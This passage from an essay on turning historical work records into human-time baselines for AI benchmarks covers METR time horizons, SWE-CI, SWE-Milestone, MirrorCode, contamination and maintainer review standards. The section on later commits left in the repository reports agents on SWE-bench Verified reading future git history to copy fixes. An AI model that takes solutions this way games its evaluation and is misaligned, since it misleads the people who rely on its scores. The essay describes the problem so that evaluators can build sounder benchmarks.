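| Tesla's driving software | Distance, at assumed speeds | Inferred |

An inferred time can be far from anyone's working time, as the mathematics exam shows. The exam has 15 questions and lasts three hours. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which gives about 5 minutes for the shortest and 24 for the longest. It then adjusted for the chance of a correct answer, which it put at 10% for the last question, by counting the time of everyone who would have to try for one person to succeed. Ten attempts at 24 minutes each give the last question a length of four hours, which is longer than the whole exam.

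METR could check some of its assumptions against AI results. For example, it assumed that the hard programming puzzles take 5 times as long as the easy ones. But AI success fell so steeply from easy to hard puzzles that the hard ones would have to take about 40 times as long to match the pattern in METR's own tasks. METR considered that unlikely and suspected that the hard puzzles are harder in ways other than length.

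Video length and job price, both easy to find in archives, also predicted AI success poorly. Longer videos were barely harder for AI systems than short ones. METR suspects this is because answering a question about a longer video doesn't take more steps. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 did not correlate significantly with a job's price range. Evaluators working from old invoices therefore can't assume that a job that paid ten times as much is a good stand-in for a task ten times as long.

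METR concluded that time horizons in software, science questions and mathematics were all doubling every two to six months. It warned that each benchmark's result is noisy and that the trends are fairly sensitive to the assumed task lengths. Several rough sources showing similar trends are decent evidence of a common trend, but weaker evidence about the level of any one horizon. Nearly all of the borrowed tasks also take minutes or hours rather than days.

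Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to avoid collecting human times for new benchmarks. They estimated each task's difficulty from which AI models had solved it, and used METR's tasks to convert difficulty into human time. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as many minutes. On the Cybench tasks that at least one model had solved, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and double the first-solve time. Two language models that estimated the times from task descriptions consistently gave higher figures.

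First-solve times are a doubtful standard, so BRIDGE's closer match to them is weak evidence that its predictions are better than the language models' estimates. METR's times come from individual contractors, so a correct conversion should give an ordinary expert's time, which is probably longer than the first-solve time. BRIDGE's predictions may match the first-solve times partly because AI models are better at hacking contests than at software tasks of the same length, which would make the predictions too short. The language models' higher estimates could then be closer to an ordinary expert's time. Liu and colleagues also had to exclude the tasks that no model had solved, and an evaluator would most need human times for tasks like those.

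### What research records show about time

A research paper can show when a project took place without showing how much work went into it. For example, Chan and colleagues consulted the list of Kaggle competitions for MLE-bench on 15 May 2024, copied the leaderboards between May and August, and published the paper in October. The project took 60 person-months if all 12 authors worked on it full-time for five months, but only about 10 if two of them did nearly all the work.

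Computer time is easier to recover from records. One attempt at all 75 competitions takes up to 1,800 hours on a graphics chip. The tests included 36 such rounds with GPT-4o and 16 with o1-preview, for a total of up to 93,600 chip-hours. Such runs can add days or weeks to a project's calendar time but few hours of active work.

Papers also leave out most of the work of choosing an idea. Suppose a researcher spends a week on each of four ideas that fail and then a week on a fifth that works. If an AI system is given the fifth idea in its instructions, the human baseline for its task is one week. If it is given only the goal, the baseline is five weeks, although a luckier researcher might have started with the right idea. PaperBench tasks are of the first kind, because the AI system is given a published paper to replicate.

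Lab notebooks fill some of these gaps, because careful researchers date their entries and record failed experiments as well as successful ones. But few people note how many hours the work in each entry took, and most notebooks stay private. Research code repositories are more likely to be public, but the session method from the previous sections works less well on them because a researcher waiting for a model to train may not commit anything for days.

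In 2022, Meta released an unusually complete training logbook for OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Engineers wrote dated notes about crashes, restarts and changes to the settings. Meta's paper on the model reports at least 35 manual restarts over two months because of hardware failures. Most papers would mention few of the problems in the logbook. An evaluator could turn some of them into tasks, such as working out why training had become unstable.

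The logbook's timestamps mostly record events in the training run, not how long people worked. If an engineer notes a crash at 23:00 and a restart at 09:00, those ten hours could include 20 minutes of repairs and a night's sleep, or a whole night of work by three people. A later entry explaining the cause of the crash would help the evaluator write the task, but the evaluator would still need to ask the engineers how long they had worked.

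### Twenty person-years for seL4

Claims about how much AI has accelerated expert work often include project totals in person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with Theorem. To show how much labor such work used to take, Anthropic cited the 20 person-years that people had spent verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware).

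The seL4 team proved that about 8,700 lines of C code behave as a detailed specification requires. Anthropic's example is a much narrower result, although Claude produced results for many libraries. It shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but these programs could still give wrong answers.

The starting points also differed. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years, with about 9 spent on reusable tools, libraries and methods and 11 on the proof itself. They expected verifying a similar kernel with the same approach to take about 6 person-years. That is a better baseline than 20 for someone who starts with those tools, though the team was probably estimating for people with its own experience.

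The total is even harder to use as a task length because it adds up several years of work by a research group, including people who were inventing the method as they went. The figure is good evidence that fully verifying a kernel took a great deal of work, but we can't calculate from it how many times faster Claude was. That would require human times for at least a few of the 123 libraries, with the same properties to prove and the same tools.

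### Eighteen months against three weeks

The prime number theorem estimates how common prime numbers are among large numbers, and its strong form puts a tighter limit on the error in that estimate. In January 2024, the mathematicians Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao started a project to write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. In September 2025, the company Math Inc. announced that its AI agent, Gauss, had completed the strong form in three weeks. The company contrasted this with the human project, which had made partial progress in 18 months.

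The AI-assisted effort was 26 times as fast in calendar time, but the human project was mostly a part-time effort by volunteers. If ten volunteers averaged two hours a week, they put in about 1,560 hours over the 18 months. If only three did, they put in 468 hours, or less than 12 weeks of full-time work for one person. The hours can't be worked out from the 18-month figure alone. The human attempt at the strong form was also censored, since it had not finished when Gauss did.

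The two efforts also differed in scope. Gauss had a single target, while Kontorovich and Tao's project included more than one route to the theorem and was meant to extend to related results, so only part of the 18 months went into the strong form.

Gauss also started later, when the volunteers' plan and partial results were already public, and mathematicians gave it outlines in ordinary language and expert guidance. The three weeks don't account for the time the earlier work saved or the hours those mathematicians spent. For a fairer comparison, an evaluator could pick one lemma (an intermediate result) that a volunteer had proved, ask how many hours it took, and give the AI the project's files from the day the volunteer began. That would measure a much smaller task, but the volunteer's hours would cover the same work from the same starting point.

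### Research problems rated by delay

OpenAI built OpenAI-Proof Q&A from 20 problems that its own researchers and engineers had encountered, such as an unexpected loss of performance or a subtle bug in training code. Each had delayed a major project by at least a day. The model gets access to the code and the files from the affected runs, and it has to find and explain the cause.

A problem can delay a project by much more or less than the working time needed to solve it. If one engineer finds a bug in six hours and the team then waits 18 hours for a new run, the project loses a day to six hours of work. If eight people stop their other work and search for an eight-hour working day, the delay is also one day, but the work comes to 64 person-hours. If the team can work on something else in the meantime, a bug that takes a week to find may delay the project very little.

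"At least a day" is also only a lower limit, so it can't be used to rank the 20 problems or place them on a time-horizon curve. It works well for selecting problems that mattered and were hard for skilled people, rather than problems that current AI systems happen to fail. The records are private, so the solutions are also less likely to be in a model's training data.

The test still gives the model help that the original team lacked, because it reveals that there is a problem with a findable cause, while the engineers may have spent part of the day deciding whether a strange result was a bug at all. OpenAI is well placed to estimate the hours, because it can presumably check the messages, run logs and commits from those days and ask the people involved. If it published the active hours and number of people for even half of the problems, outsiders could compare those problems with METR's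 tasks.

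## Turning a past project into a task an AI can attempt

A reliable count of hours is useful to an evaluator only if an AI system can attempt the same work. To set up the task, the evaluator chooses the project states where it starts and ends, writes instructions, builds tests, removes material from after the starting state, and checks that the task is solvable. Finally, the evaluator works out how many of the recorded hours belong to the task. Every earlier step can change this number.

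Suppose a developer logs 120 hours over six weeks while she adds offline editing to a note-taking app.

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Interviewing users and deciding what to build | 14 |
| A method of merging edits that she tried and abandoned | 22 |
| The merging method that shipped | 60 |
| Tests | 8 |
| Documentation | 6 |
| Fixes to unrelated bugs in the same weeks | 10 |

An AI system that receives a description of offline editing doesn't have to interview anyone, so the interview hours don't count toward the task. If the evaluator's tests also ignore the documentation and the unrelated bugs, 90 of the project's 120 hours count. If the description also names the merging method that worked, only 68 do. Using the full 120 hours would overstate the task length by a third in the first case and by three quarters in the second.

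### Where the work starts and ends

The obvious choice is to start the task at the last commit before work on a feature began and end it at the commit that completes the feature. Somebody has to read the history to find those commits, and old code often no longer runs, so people who build benchmarks automatically tend to choose spans of commits that are easy to test.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, looked for stretches of history in which a project's dependencies, the outside libraries it needs, stay the same. One software environment can then run both the first version and the last. They found 8,311 such stretches in 4,923 Python projects, and 137 survived checks that the tests ran and that the two versions differed by at least five passing tests. The researchers ranked these by time span and number of commits and kept the top 100, which average 233 days and 71 commits. (The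 published release has since grown to 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).)

A stretch like this begins when someone changes a library and ends just before the next such change, so it can start partway through one feature and end partway through another. If the developer of the note-taking app had updated a library in her third week, the AI would start with half of her work already done, and her 120 hours would include work the AI didn't have to do.

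*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark formerly called EvoClaw, divides project histories into units of work meant to make sense on their own. For each of seven open-source projects, AI agents grouped the commits between two releases into milestones. One agent picked "seed" commits that began a new line of development. Other agents added commits that touched the same files, dated from about the same time or referred to the same issue. The agents then worked out which milestones depended on which, split the largest and merged the smallest. This produced 98 graded milestones, with an average change of 570 lines.

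A milestone is closer to a task than an arbitrary stretch of 233 days, but it is harder to work out how many hours people spent on it. To make the code run at every milestone, the program replays commits in order of dependency instead of date, so one milestone can combine work from different months. In scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a human annotator put 37 bug fixes under one heading, and the program spread them over eight milestones. When a single squashed commit dominated a milestone, an agent split the commit into smaller pieces, which have no timestamps of their own. An evaluator could still assign the time between two consecutive commits in the log to the later one, but would have to guess how to divide the time before a squashed commit among its pieces.

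### Instructions written with hindsight

The original team had to work out what to build, often while building it, but the AI receives a specification from someone who has seen the finished work.

In SWE-Milestone, an AI agent reads the finished change and drafts a specification of its requirements, which people then review. One milestone in go-zero, a framework for web services, moves the project to a new version of the library that connects it to the Redis database. The specification gives the library's new location, explains how one of its interfaces has changed, names the methods to write and lists about forty updated dependencies. The original developers presumably learned some of this from release notes and failed builds. Their record would include the time that took, but the AI attempting the task doesn't need that time because the specification gives it the information.

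Deng and colleagues tried to limit such help. Their specifications are supposed to describe behavior without revealing the implementation or the tests, but 71% of the milestones needed at least one revision. Of these revisions, 39% removed details of the implementation and 31% removed details of the tests, which suggests that writers easily include hints when they have the answer at hand.

Giving the AI the original ticket instead would keep the task closer to what the developers faced. But Deng and colleagues found that original issues are often too vague, out of date or unrelated to what the team finally built. An AI could follow such a ticket sensibly and still fail tests that require a particular format or function name. Precise instructions make the tests fair, but they let the AI skip work that is included in the developers' recorded hours. I expect this mismatch to matter most for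 long projects, where more of the time goes into deciding what to do.

Hindsight can also make a task harder. The developer of the note-taking app could drop a feature that turned out to be awkward, or word an error message however she liked, but an AI that has to match her finished app can't do either.

### Tests and solvability

Evaluators usually take tests from the project's end state. Some check that the new feature exists, so they fail on the old code and should pass once the work is done. Others check that nothing else broke, so they pass from the start and should keep passing. SWE-Milestone has an average of 17 new-feature tests and 6,218 tests of existing behavior per milestone.

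Tests also determine how much of the old project the AI has to repeat. A SWE-CI task covers at least 1,000 changed lines, but the two versions may differ by as few as five passing tests. If an AI can pass those five tests with a week's work, the human baseline is the time a person would need for that work, even if the log contains months of other changes.

In SWE-CI, the AI can also read the tests that decide its score. In each of up to 20 rounds, an architect agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, which a programmer agent then carries out. The original developers did not start with a complete set of tests for code they would write months later, so their hours include working out what the code should do, which the architect can learn from the tests.

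To check that a task is solvable, an evaluator can run the tests on the original solution. Passing shows that a solution exists, but not that anyone could find it from the instructions. Deng and colleagues also gave each specification to a strong coding agent, looked at the tests it failed, and added the smallest missing detail that a reader could not have inferred. After several rounds, the best models scored 80–90% on single milestones. This procedure removes unfair tasks, but each added detail also makes the task a little shorter for a person, so an evaluator should set the human time only after the final revision of the instructions.

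### Later commits left in the repository

Git keeps a project's whole history in a hidden folder. If an evaluator switches a current copy of the project back to an old commit, the visible files change but the later commits stay in that folder. An AI agent can list them with one command, search their messages for the name of the feature it was asked to build, and copy the solution.

In September 2025, researchers at Meta reported that agents working on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs described earlier, had looked through future commits and found fixes or detailed descriptions of them. An agent may do this without intending to cheat, since searching a project's history is a normal way to learn why the code looks as it does.

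Copying only the history up to the start commit into a new repository hides the later work more safely than deleting its branch, because tags, other branches and Git's log of recent positions can still lead to the work after the branch is deleted. Deleting all history is simpler, but it removes earlier explanations that the original developers could read, and a person would need longer without them. The evaluator also has to check outside the repository, because a newer version of the same library may already be installed on the test machine, and an agent with internet access can download the finished project.

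### Why 233 days is not a task length

Chen and colleagues don't convert their 233 days into human hours, and the figure is a poor basis for doing so. One person working full-time would put in about 1,330 hours over that period, but the average span has only one commit every 3.3 days, and the projects' developers may have spent most of their time on other work.

The methods for commit logs give much lower totals. If each of the 71 commits forms its own session and gets a 30-minute lead-in, the total is 35.5 hours. With its default settings, *git hours* credits at most two hours per commit, for a maximum of 142 hours. Buchner and Riehle's flat rate for widely spaced commits would give at least 306 hours. These totals differ by a factor of almost nine, and none of them isolates the work needed to pass the tests. SWE-CI also keeps only each project's main branch, where one commit may combine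 weeks of squashed work.

The average of 233 days also partly reflects how the researchers selected the tasks. They preferred long spans, and their ranking doesn't distinguish a busy project from one that nobody touched for five months.

The human times in SWE-Milestone are estimates. SWE-Milestone estimates that the average milestone would take a person one to three days in six of its seven projects, and four hours to one day in the other, go-zero. Scikit-learn has 12 milestones, so its estimates add up to between 12 and 36 working days. Those milestones come from a release that took seven months and 373 commits, but they include only 201 of the commits. Seven months contain about 150 working days, which is 4 to 13 times the estimated work, even though several people contributed to the release.

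An evaluator can run those 12 milestones as 12 short tasks or as one long one. When each milestone was run separately, starting from the original developers' code, the leading models of early 2026 scored above 80%. When an agent had to build each milestone on its own earlier work, the best score was 38%. The score combines new features completed with old ones left intact. Early mistakes spread to later milestones faster than the agents repaired them. The evaluator could use the total of 12 to 36 days as a task length only for the connected version, and only by counting the whole chain as one success or failure.

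### MirrorCode and rebuilding existing programs

*MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI developed with METR and released in June 2026, avoids several of these problems by using a finished program as the specification. An AI system has to rebuild one of 25 existing programs without seeing its source code. The programs include Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, interpreters and cryptography software. One of them is pkl, Apple's configuration language, which has 61,000 lines of code according to Clark (2026).

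The AI can run the original program with any input and see the output. It also gets the documentation and some example tests, but no internet access. Epoch AI holds back an average of 34% of the tests, so an AI can't pass by storing the expected answers in a table. The new program is scored in an environment without the original, so an AI can't pass by submitting a wrapper around it. The AI solves a task only if its program's output, including error messages, exactly matches the original's on every test.

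The best-known result is for gotree, a toolkit for evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one on a rarely used command for date annotations. Epoch AI considers this near-perfect, although it counts as a failure under the benchmark's rule.

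The range of 2 to 17 weeks is a wide guess. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, which would make Claude between 6 and 49 times as fast as a person. To finish in two weeks, a person would have to write 200 lines an hour, which seems optimistic unless the new program is much shorter than the original. The range also leaves the task's place on a time-horizon curve very uncertain. With a slope of 1, a system with a 160-hour horizon should succeed 67% of the time if the task takes a person 80 hours, but only 19% of the time if it takes 680. For the hardest programs, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives an even less precise estimate of weeks to months.

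At launch, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 44%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every tested model reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none rebuilt any of the largest. Even failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. One run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

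The current leaderboard is harder because it drops the small programs. It keeps the 15 medium and large ones, each in two programming languages, usually Go and Ada. A model gets three attempts at each of the 30 tasks, with up to 10 billion tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and seven days per attempt. The 19-day run would exceed the time limit. The leaderboard's scores are not comparable with the 56% from June because that figure included small programs and came from runs with different budgets. Epoch AI still describes the benchmark as not fully solved.

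If an evaluator replaced the guess for gotree with hours from its commit log, the baseline would measure how long it took to create gotree, which is a different task from rebuilding it. The creators had to decide which commands biologists needed, choose file formats, respond to users, and replace parts that worked badly. Someone who rebuilds the program can settle any question about its behavior by running it. Rebuilding still takes design work, because the AI can't see the source code and has to devise a structure for the whole program.

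Rebuilding a program is in some ways more work than creating it. The creators could use libraries that others had written, which MirrorCode doesn't allow, and they didn't have to reproduce another program's odd error messages. Still, I suspect creating a program usually takes longer, especially if it grew over several years. The ratio of creation time to rebuilding time probably varies too much between programs for a single correction, and timing a few people as they rebuild medium-sized programs would be more informative than further work on the logs.

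### Solutions in the training data

All but three of MirrorCode's programs are public, and models have probably been trained on much of their source code. This contamination inflates time horizons. If an AI has memorized half of a 200-hour project, the task is easier for the AI but still counts as 200 hours of human work.

Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorized them. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorization did not dominate the results but may have contributed to them.

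The successes are stronger evidence than the failures because they suggest that a model can rebuild a program it can't reproduce from memory. The failures are harder to interpret because large, well-known programs are probably both more likely to be memorized and harder to rebuild, so a model could fail at one even if memory helped it considerably. A model might also remember how a program is organized without being able to reproduce its text, and a screen for memorized code could miss that.

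Deng and colleagues, whose benchmark also uses well-known public projects, take the large differences between leading models' scores as a sign that contamination has little effect on the ranking. This is weak evidence, because the models may have memorized different amounts. The researchers accept that they can't rule out memorization of individual milestones, and suggest using newly merged commits or private repositories.

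### What the remedies cost

Using private code is the most direct way to avoid testing a model on solutions it has already seen. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses code that the company licensed from businesses, with work such as billing, tax calculations and moving customers between systems. The best result, from Claude Fable 5.1, was 38.8%. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, so a single task can change a model's score by ten percentage points. Outsiders also can't inspect private code for unfair tests, and the evaluator needs assurance that AI companies won't train on what their models read during the test.

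A license could also cover the company's time sheets. The evaluator would then have measured hours, the finished work and some protection against contamination.

Recent public work avoids contamination only for models whose training data end before the work was published. Using a long project therefore means waiting for it to finish. If a model's training data end in January and a seven-month project begins on February 1, the task won't exist until September, when a newer model may already have been trained on the first half of the project. Recent work may also include code written by AI agents, so private projects from before such agents became common are the main source of uncontaminated tasks whose recorded hours are purely human.

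Asking for the program in another language makes copying from memory harder. MirrorCode's 22 public programs come in six languages each, making 132 tasks, and few models' training data will probably have included a version of gotree in Ada. But a model that has memorized the original's structure and algorithms can still translate them. Any recorded hours also no longer measure the same task, because the original team wrote in a different language with different libraries. Tests that call the original code's internal functions stop working, so the method suits programs that an evaluator can judge entirely by their output.

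## Differences between the original workers and the AI being tested

The developer of the note-taking app logged 90 hours on work that an evaluator could ask an AI system to repeat. She already knew the app, she kept working until her colleagues accepted the result, and she used the tools available at the time. An AI working under different conditions may face an easier or harder task than the one that took her 90 hours.

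### Knowing the code

Kwa and colleagues use "context" to mean what experienced employees know that is neither in the task description nor familiar to most outside experts. For example, a maintainer fixing a bug remembers similar bugs, knows where in the code to look, and knows whether the organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

To find out how much time having context saves, the researchers took five recent issues from one of METR's own repositories and recorded how long the maintainers took to complete them. They split one issue into two because it contained unrelated jobs, making six tasks. They report contractor times for four of these. Maintainers graded the solutions as they would review a pull request. A solution scored 1 if they could merge it as it stood, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging, and 0 if it needed a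 fundamental rewrite.

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16.2 | 76 min | 1 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, second part (slightly altered) | 5 min | 69 min | 13.8 | 64 min | 1 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min | 0.75 |

Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a maintainer on the four fixes. But three of the fixes took the maintainer only five minutes, and the contractors' extra time was similar on all four, at 64 to 93 minutes. An evaluator could therefore fit the data either by multiplying a maintainer's time by 5 to 18 or by adding about 80 minutes to it. These rules give very different estimates for longer tasks. If a maintainer logged 10 hours, multiplying gives 50 to 180 hours for a newcomer, while adding gives about 11 hours and 20 minutes.

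The right figure for a 10-hour job is probably somewhere in between. Contractors often lost time because they didn't know a tool, such as the data-tracking program DVC, which they would have to learn only once. But a 10-hour job usually involves more of the code than a five-minute one, so there is more to learn. The contractor on Issue 8 hadn't produced a mergeable solution after 113 minutes, so the true ratio for that task is higher than 5.7.

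A second small test suggests that the ratio shrinks as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues had contractors attempt six tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose annotators estimated how long each task would take someone with some familiarity with the code. On four tasks estimated at less than 15 minutes, contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean was 33 minutes, about eight times the 3.9 minutes the researchers had assigned to that category. On two tasks estimated at one to four hours, contractors averaged 132 minutes, against an assigned time of 120. Two longer tasks are too few to be conclusive, and the comparison is with estimates instead of maintainers' recorded times, but the result fits a fixed amount of extra time to get started better than a fixed multiple.

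In a project that lasts months, a newcomer has time to become familiar with the code. Suppose a newcomer works at a quarter of a maintainer's speed for the first 40 hours, at half speed for the next 120, and at full speed after that. A job that takes a maintainer 10 hours would take the newcomer 40. A job that takes a maintainer 500 hours would take the newcomer 590, because the newcomer would do 70 hours' worth of work in the first 160 hours and the remaining 430 hours' worth at full speed. The ratio of the newcomer's time to the maintainer's falls from 4 on the shorter job to 1.18 on the longer one.

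Real newcomers may learn more slowly. According to a source cited by Kwa and colleagues, onboarding, the period in which a new employee learns the job, lasts from a few weeks to more than a year. If it takes a year, someone new to a three-month project never reaches full speed. Records of programs that one person started from scratch are the safest in this respect, because nobody can be familiar with code that doesn't exist yet, though that person may still have known the subject well or written a similar program before.

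### Whose time should count

Whether to use a maintainer's time or a newcomer's as the baseline depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company deciding whether to give an AI its maintainers' work should use the maintainers' hours, because those are the hours it would save. An evaluator who wants to put a task on METR's scale needs a newcomer's time.

Some evidence suggests that a newcomer's time also predicts AI success better than a maintainer's. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes on METR's tasks. On a curve with a slope of 1, the maintainers' times in the table predict an average success rate of 83% on the four fixes, and the contractors' times predict 31%. o1 averaged 43%, which is closer to the contractors' figure. Issue 11 shows why. It required simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes, yet o1 and two other models failed in about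 30 attempts.

Kwa and colleagues found that the AI systems had knowledge of tools and techniques that the contractors lacked, but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. On a well-known public project, a newer model may resemble a maintainer in some ways, because its training data probably included the code and years of discussion about it. Using a newcomer's time as the baseline for such a project could make the AI look more capable than it would on private code.

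The original workers' skill affects the baseline separately from their familiarity with the project. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, January 2026), Thomas Kwa notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors. The leading developers of a famous open-source project may be as fast as those engineers, in which case their hours would underestimate the time an ordinary professional needs, even after a correction for familiarity. A specification written with hindsight makes the recorded hours too long instead, because it gives the AI some of the context that the original developers had to acquire.

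### Passing tests and being accepted

Developers on an established project usually work until a maintainer accepts their code. Their recorded hours can include writing documentation and tests and making changes a reviewer asked for. An AI that only has to pass the project's tests can skip much of this work.

In August 2025, METR compared the two standards on 18 issues from its earlier trial with open-source developers. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The maintainers had taken 20 minutes to four hours per issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR gave the issues to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ran the original developers' tests, which the model couldn't see. The model passed 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

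METR then read 15 of the solutions, and none was fit to merge. Eleven had failed the tests. The four that passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three of them had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four mergeable, about a third of the average time for the original work. If a person could save a third of the time by stopping as soon as the tests passed, the full recorded hours would overstate the length of the tests-only task by half.

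That correction is very rough. METR's staff made the repair estimates but had not written the original solutions, and repairing someone else's code is different work from writing it properly the first time. Both projects also have hundreds of contributors and strict rules, while a small company that needs a script quickly may accept the first version that passes the tests.

In a larger study by METR, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to issues in SWE-bench Verified and 47 human solutions that the projects had merged years before. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each solution. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions. METR used this rate as its human baseline and divided the AI systems' acceptance rates by it, so a rate of 34% counted as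 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

The 68% figure is a reason not to treat a past merge as proof that work met a fixed standard. Some of the rejections may be due to the setting, since the maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks and were judging old issues. Reviewers also disagree about what is good enough. On average, they rated the human solutions as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejected ones must have come close.

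The AI systems also had a disadvantage, because they got only one attempt. A developer normally revises a pull request after a reviewer comments on it, and the recorded hours may include those revisions. An evaluator who uses the full hours should let the AI respond to a review too. If the AI gets only one attempt, the fair comparison is with the hours up to the first submission. Developers in METR's earlier trial reported time before and after review separately, but few archives separate the two.

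The choice of standard for success can change a time horizon more than most errors in the hours do. Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* reports that the horizon in METR's study falls from 50 minutes to 8 when success requires a maintainer's approval. Such a drop is plausible even if maintainers reject only half of the solutions that pass the tests. On a curve with a slope of 1, a system with a 50-minute horizon passes the tests on 86% of 8-minute tasks. If maintainers reject half of those solutions, the success rate is 43%, which is below the 50% that defines the horizon.

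### What newer models have changed

The newest model in METR's March study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and models have since become much better at meeting maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its tasks and listed the faults that would stop them from merging a solution. A solution with any of these faults scores zero. The others get a score that also reflects qualities such as readability.

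On the 50 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives the same figure for Opus 4.8 and 29.3% for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced harder tasks, whose reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Because no solution can score more than 100%, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's attempts must have had no faults that would stop a merge.

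The August 2025 finding that none of the 15 solutions was mergeable is out of date. The gap between passing tests and being accepted has narrowed, but evaluators can't yet ignore it. For example, Cognition's graders look for repairs that fix a bug in one place but leave the same bug in closely related code. A project's old tests could easily miss the remaining bug.

Old tests can also be wrong about what they do check. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that an independent judge disputed the tests' verdict in 32.4% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro, which inherits its tests from the original projects, and in 1.4% of runs on DeepSWE, whose creators wrote the checks by hand. A disputed verdict can mean that the tests accepted a bad solution or rejected a good one, so these errors can raise or lower the AI's score.

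Better grading takes time. The maintainers who wrote the FrontierCode tasks spent more than 40 hours on each, far longer than a few commissioned attempts at a two-hour task would take. For a 160-hour task, 40 hours is about a quarter of the time for a single attempt, although grading criteria for such a long task would probably take longer to write. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) grades 100 tasks in a similar way, with partial credit for what works and zero for changes that should never be merged.

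Submitting the AI's work to the live project and seeing whether the maintainers merge it would not reliably measure its quality, because their decisions vary for reasons unrelated to quality. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 73.5% of the AI pull requests in its sample, many of which introduced new style warnings. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) documents other maintainers rejecting AI work on principle or because it looks AI-generated, and most of the pull requests in that study got no comment or review.

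Knowing that an AI wrote the code can change a reviewer's opinion even when the automatic checks pass. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 146 reviewers said they were less willing to accept a refactoring (a reorganization of existing code) without further explanation when an AI wrote it than when a human did, while 21 said they were more willing. Projects may also become stricter over time. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found falling merge rates for AI-written tests and documentation but rising rates for new functions. Hiding the author from the reviewer, as METR did, removes the effect of knowing that an AI wrote the code but not the effect of changing standards.

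### Work with and without AI tools

If the original worker used AI, the recorded hours can be far too short for a baseline of unassisted human work. METR's *Notes* mention an Anthropic report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In the Codex repository, Epoch AI found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor's merged work would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI.

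If the original workers used AI, multiplying their recorded hours by eight could overstate the time they would have needed without it, because people who can produce code easily also produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa argues in one of METR's notes that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code implies that Anthropic's individual researchers are plausibly more than twice as productive. If someone logged 40 hours with AI, a factor of two gives 80 unassisted hours and a factor of eight gives 320. Neither factor was measured on a fixed task, as a baseline requires.

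Evaluators also can't use a model's benchmark score to decide how much to correct a record for the AI help the original workers had. They can't assume, for example, that a record made with a model that scores twice as high needs twice the correction. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) examined a 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 and five model upgrades in Claude Code, and found that access to higher-scoring models did not lead to more work getting done. That result compares AI models with each other, so there could still be a large gain over working without AI.

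Measuring the gain directly has become harder because many developers no longer want to work without AI. In August 2025 METR started a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, which again randomly assigned whether a developer could use AI on each task. METR (2026) reported in February that more people were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

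The drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed, but METR believes the main reason was that developers expected more from AI. One developer said they avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours by hand. These are the tasks for which an evaluator would most want an unassisted time. The next section discusses how such choices affect a sample.

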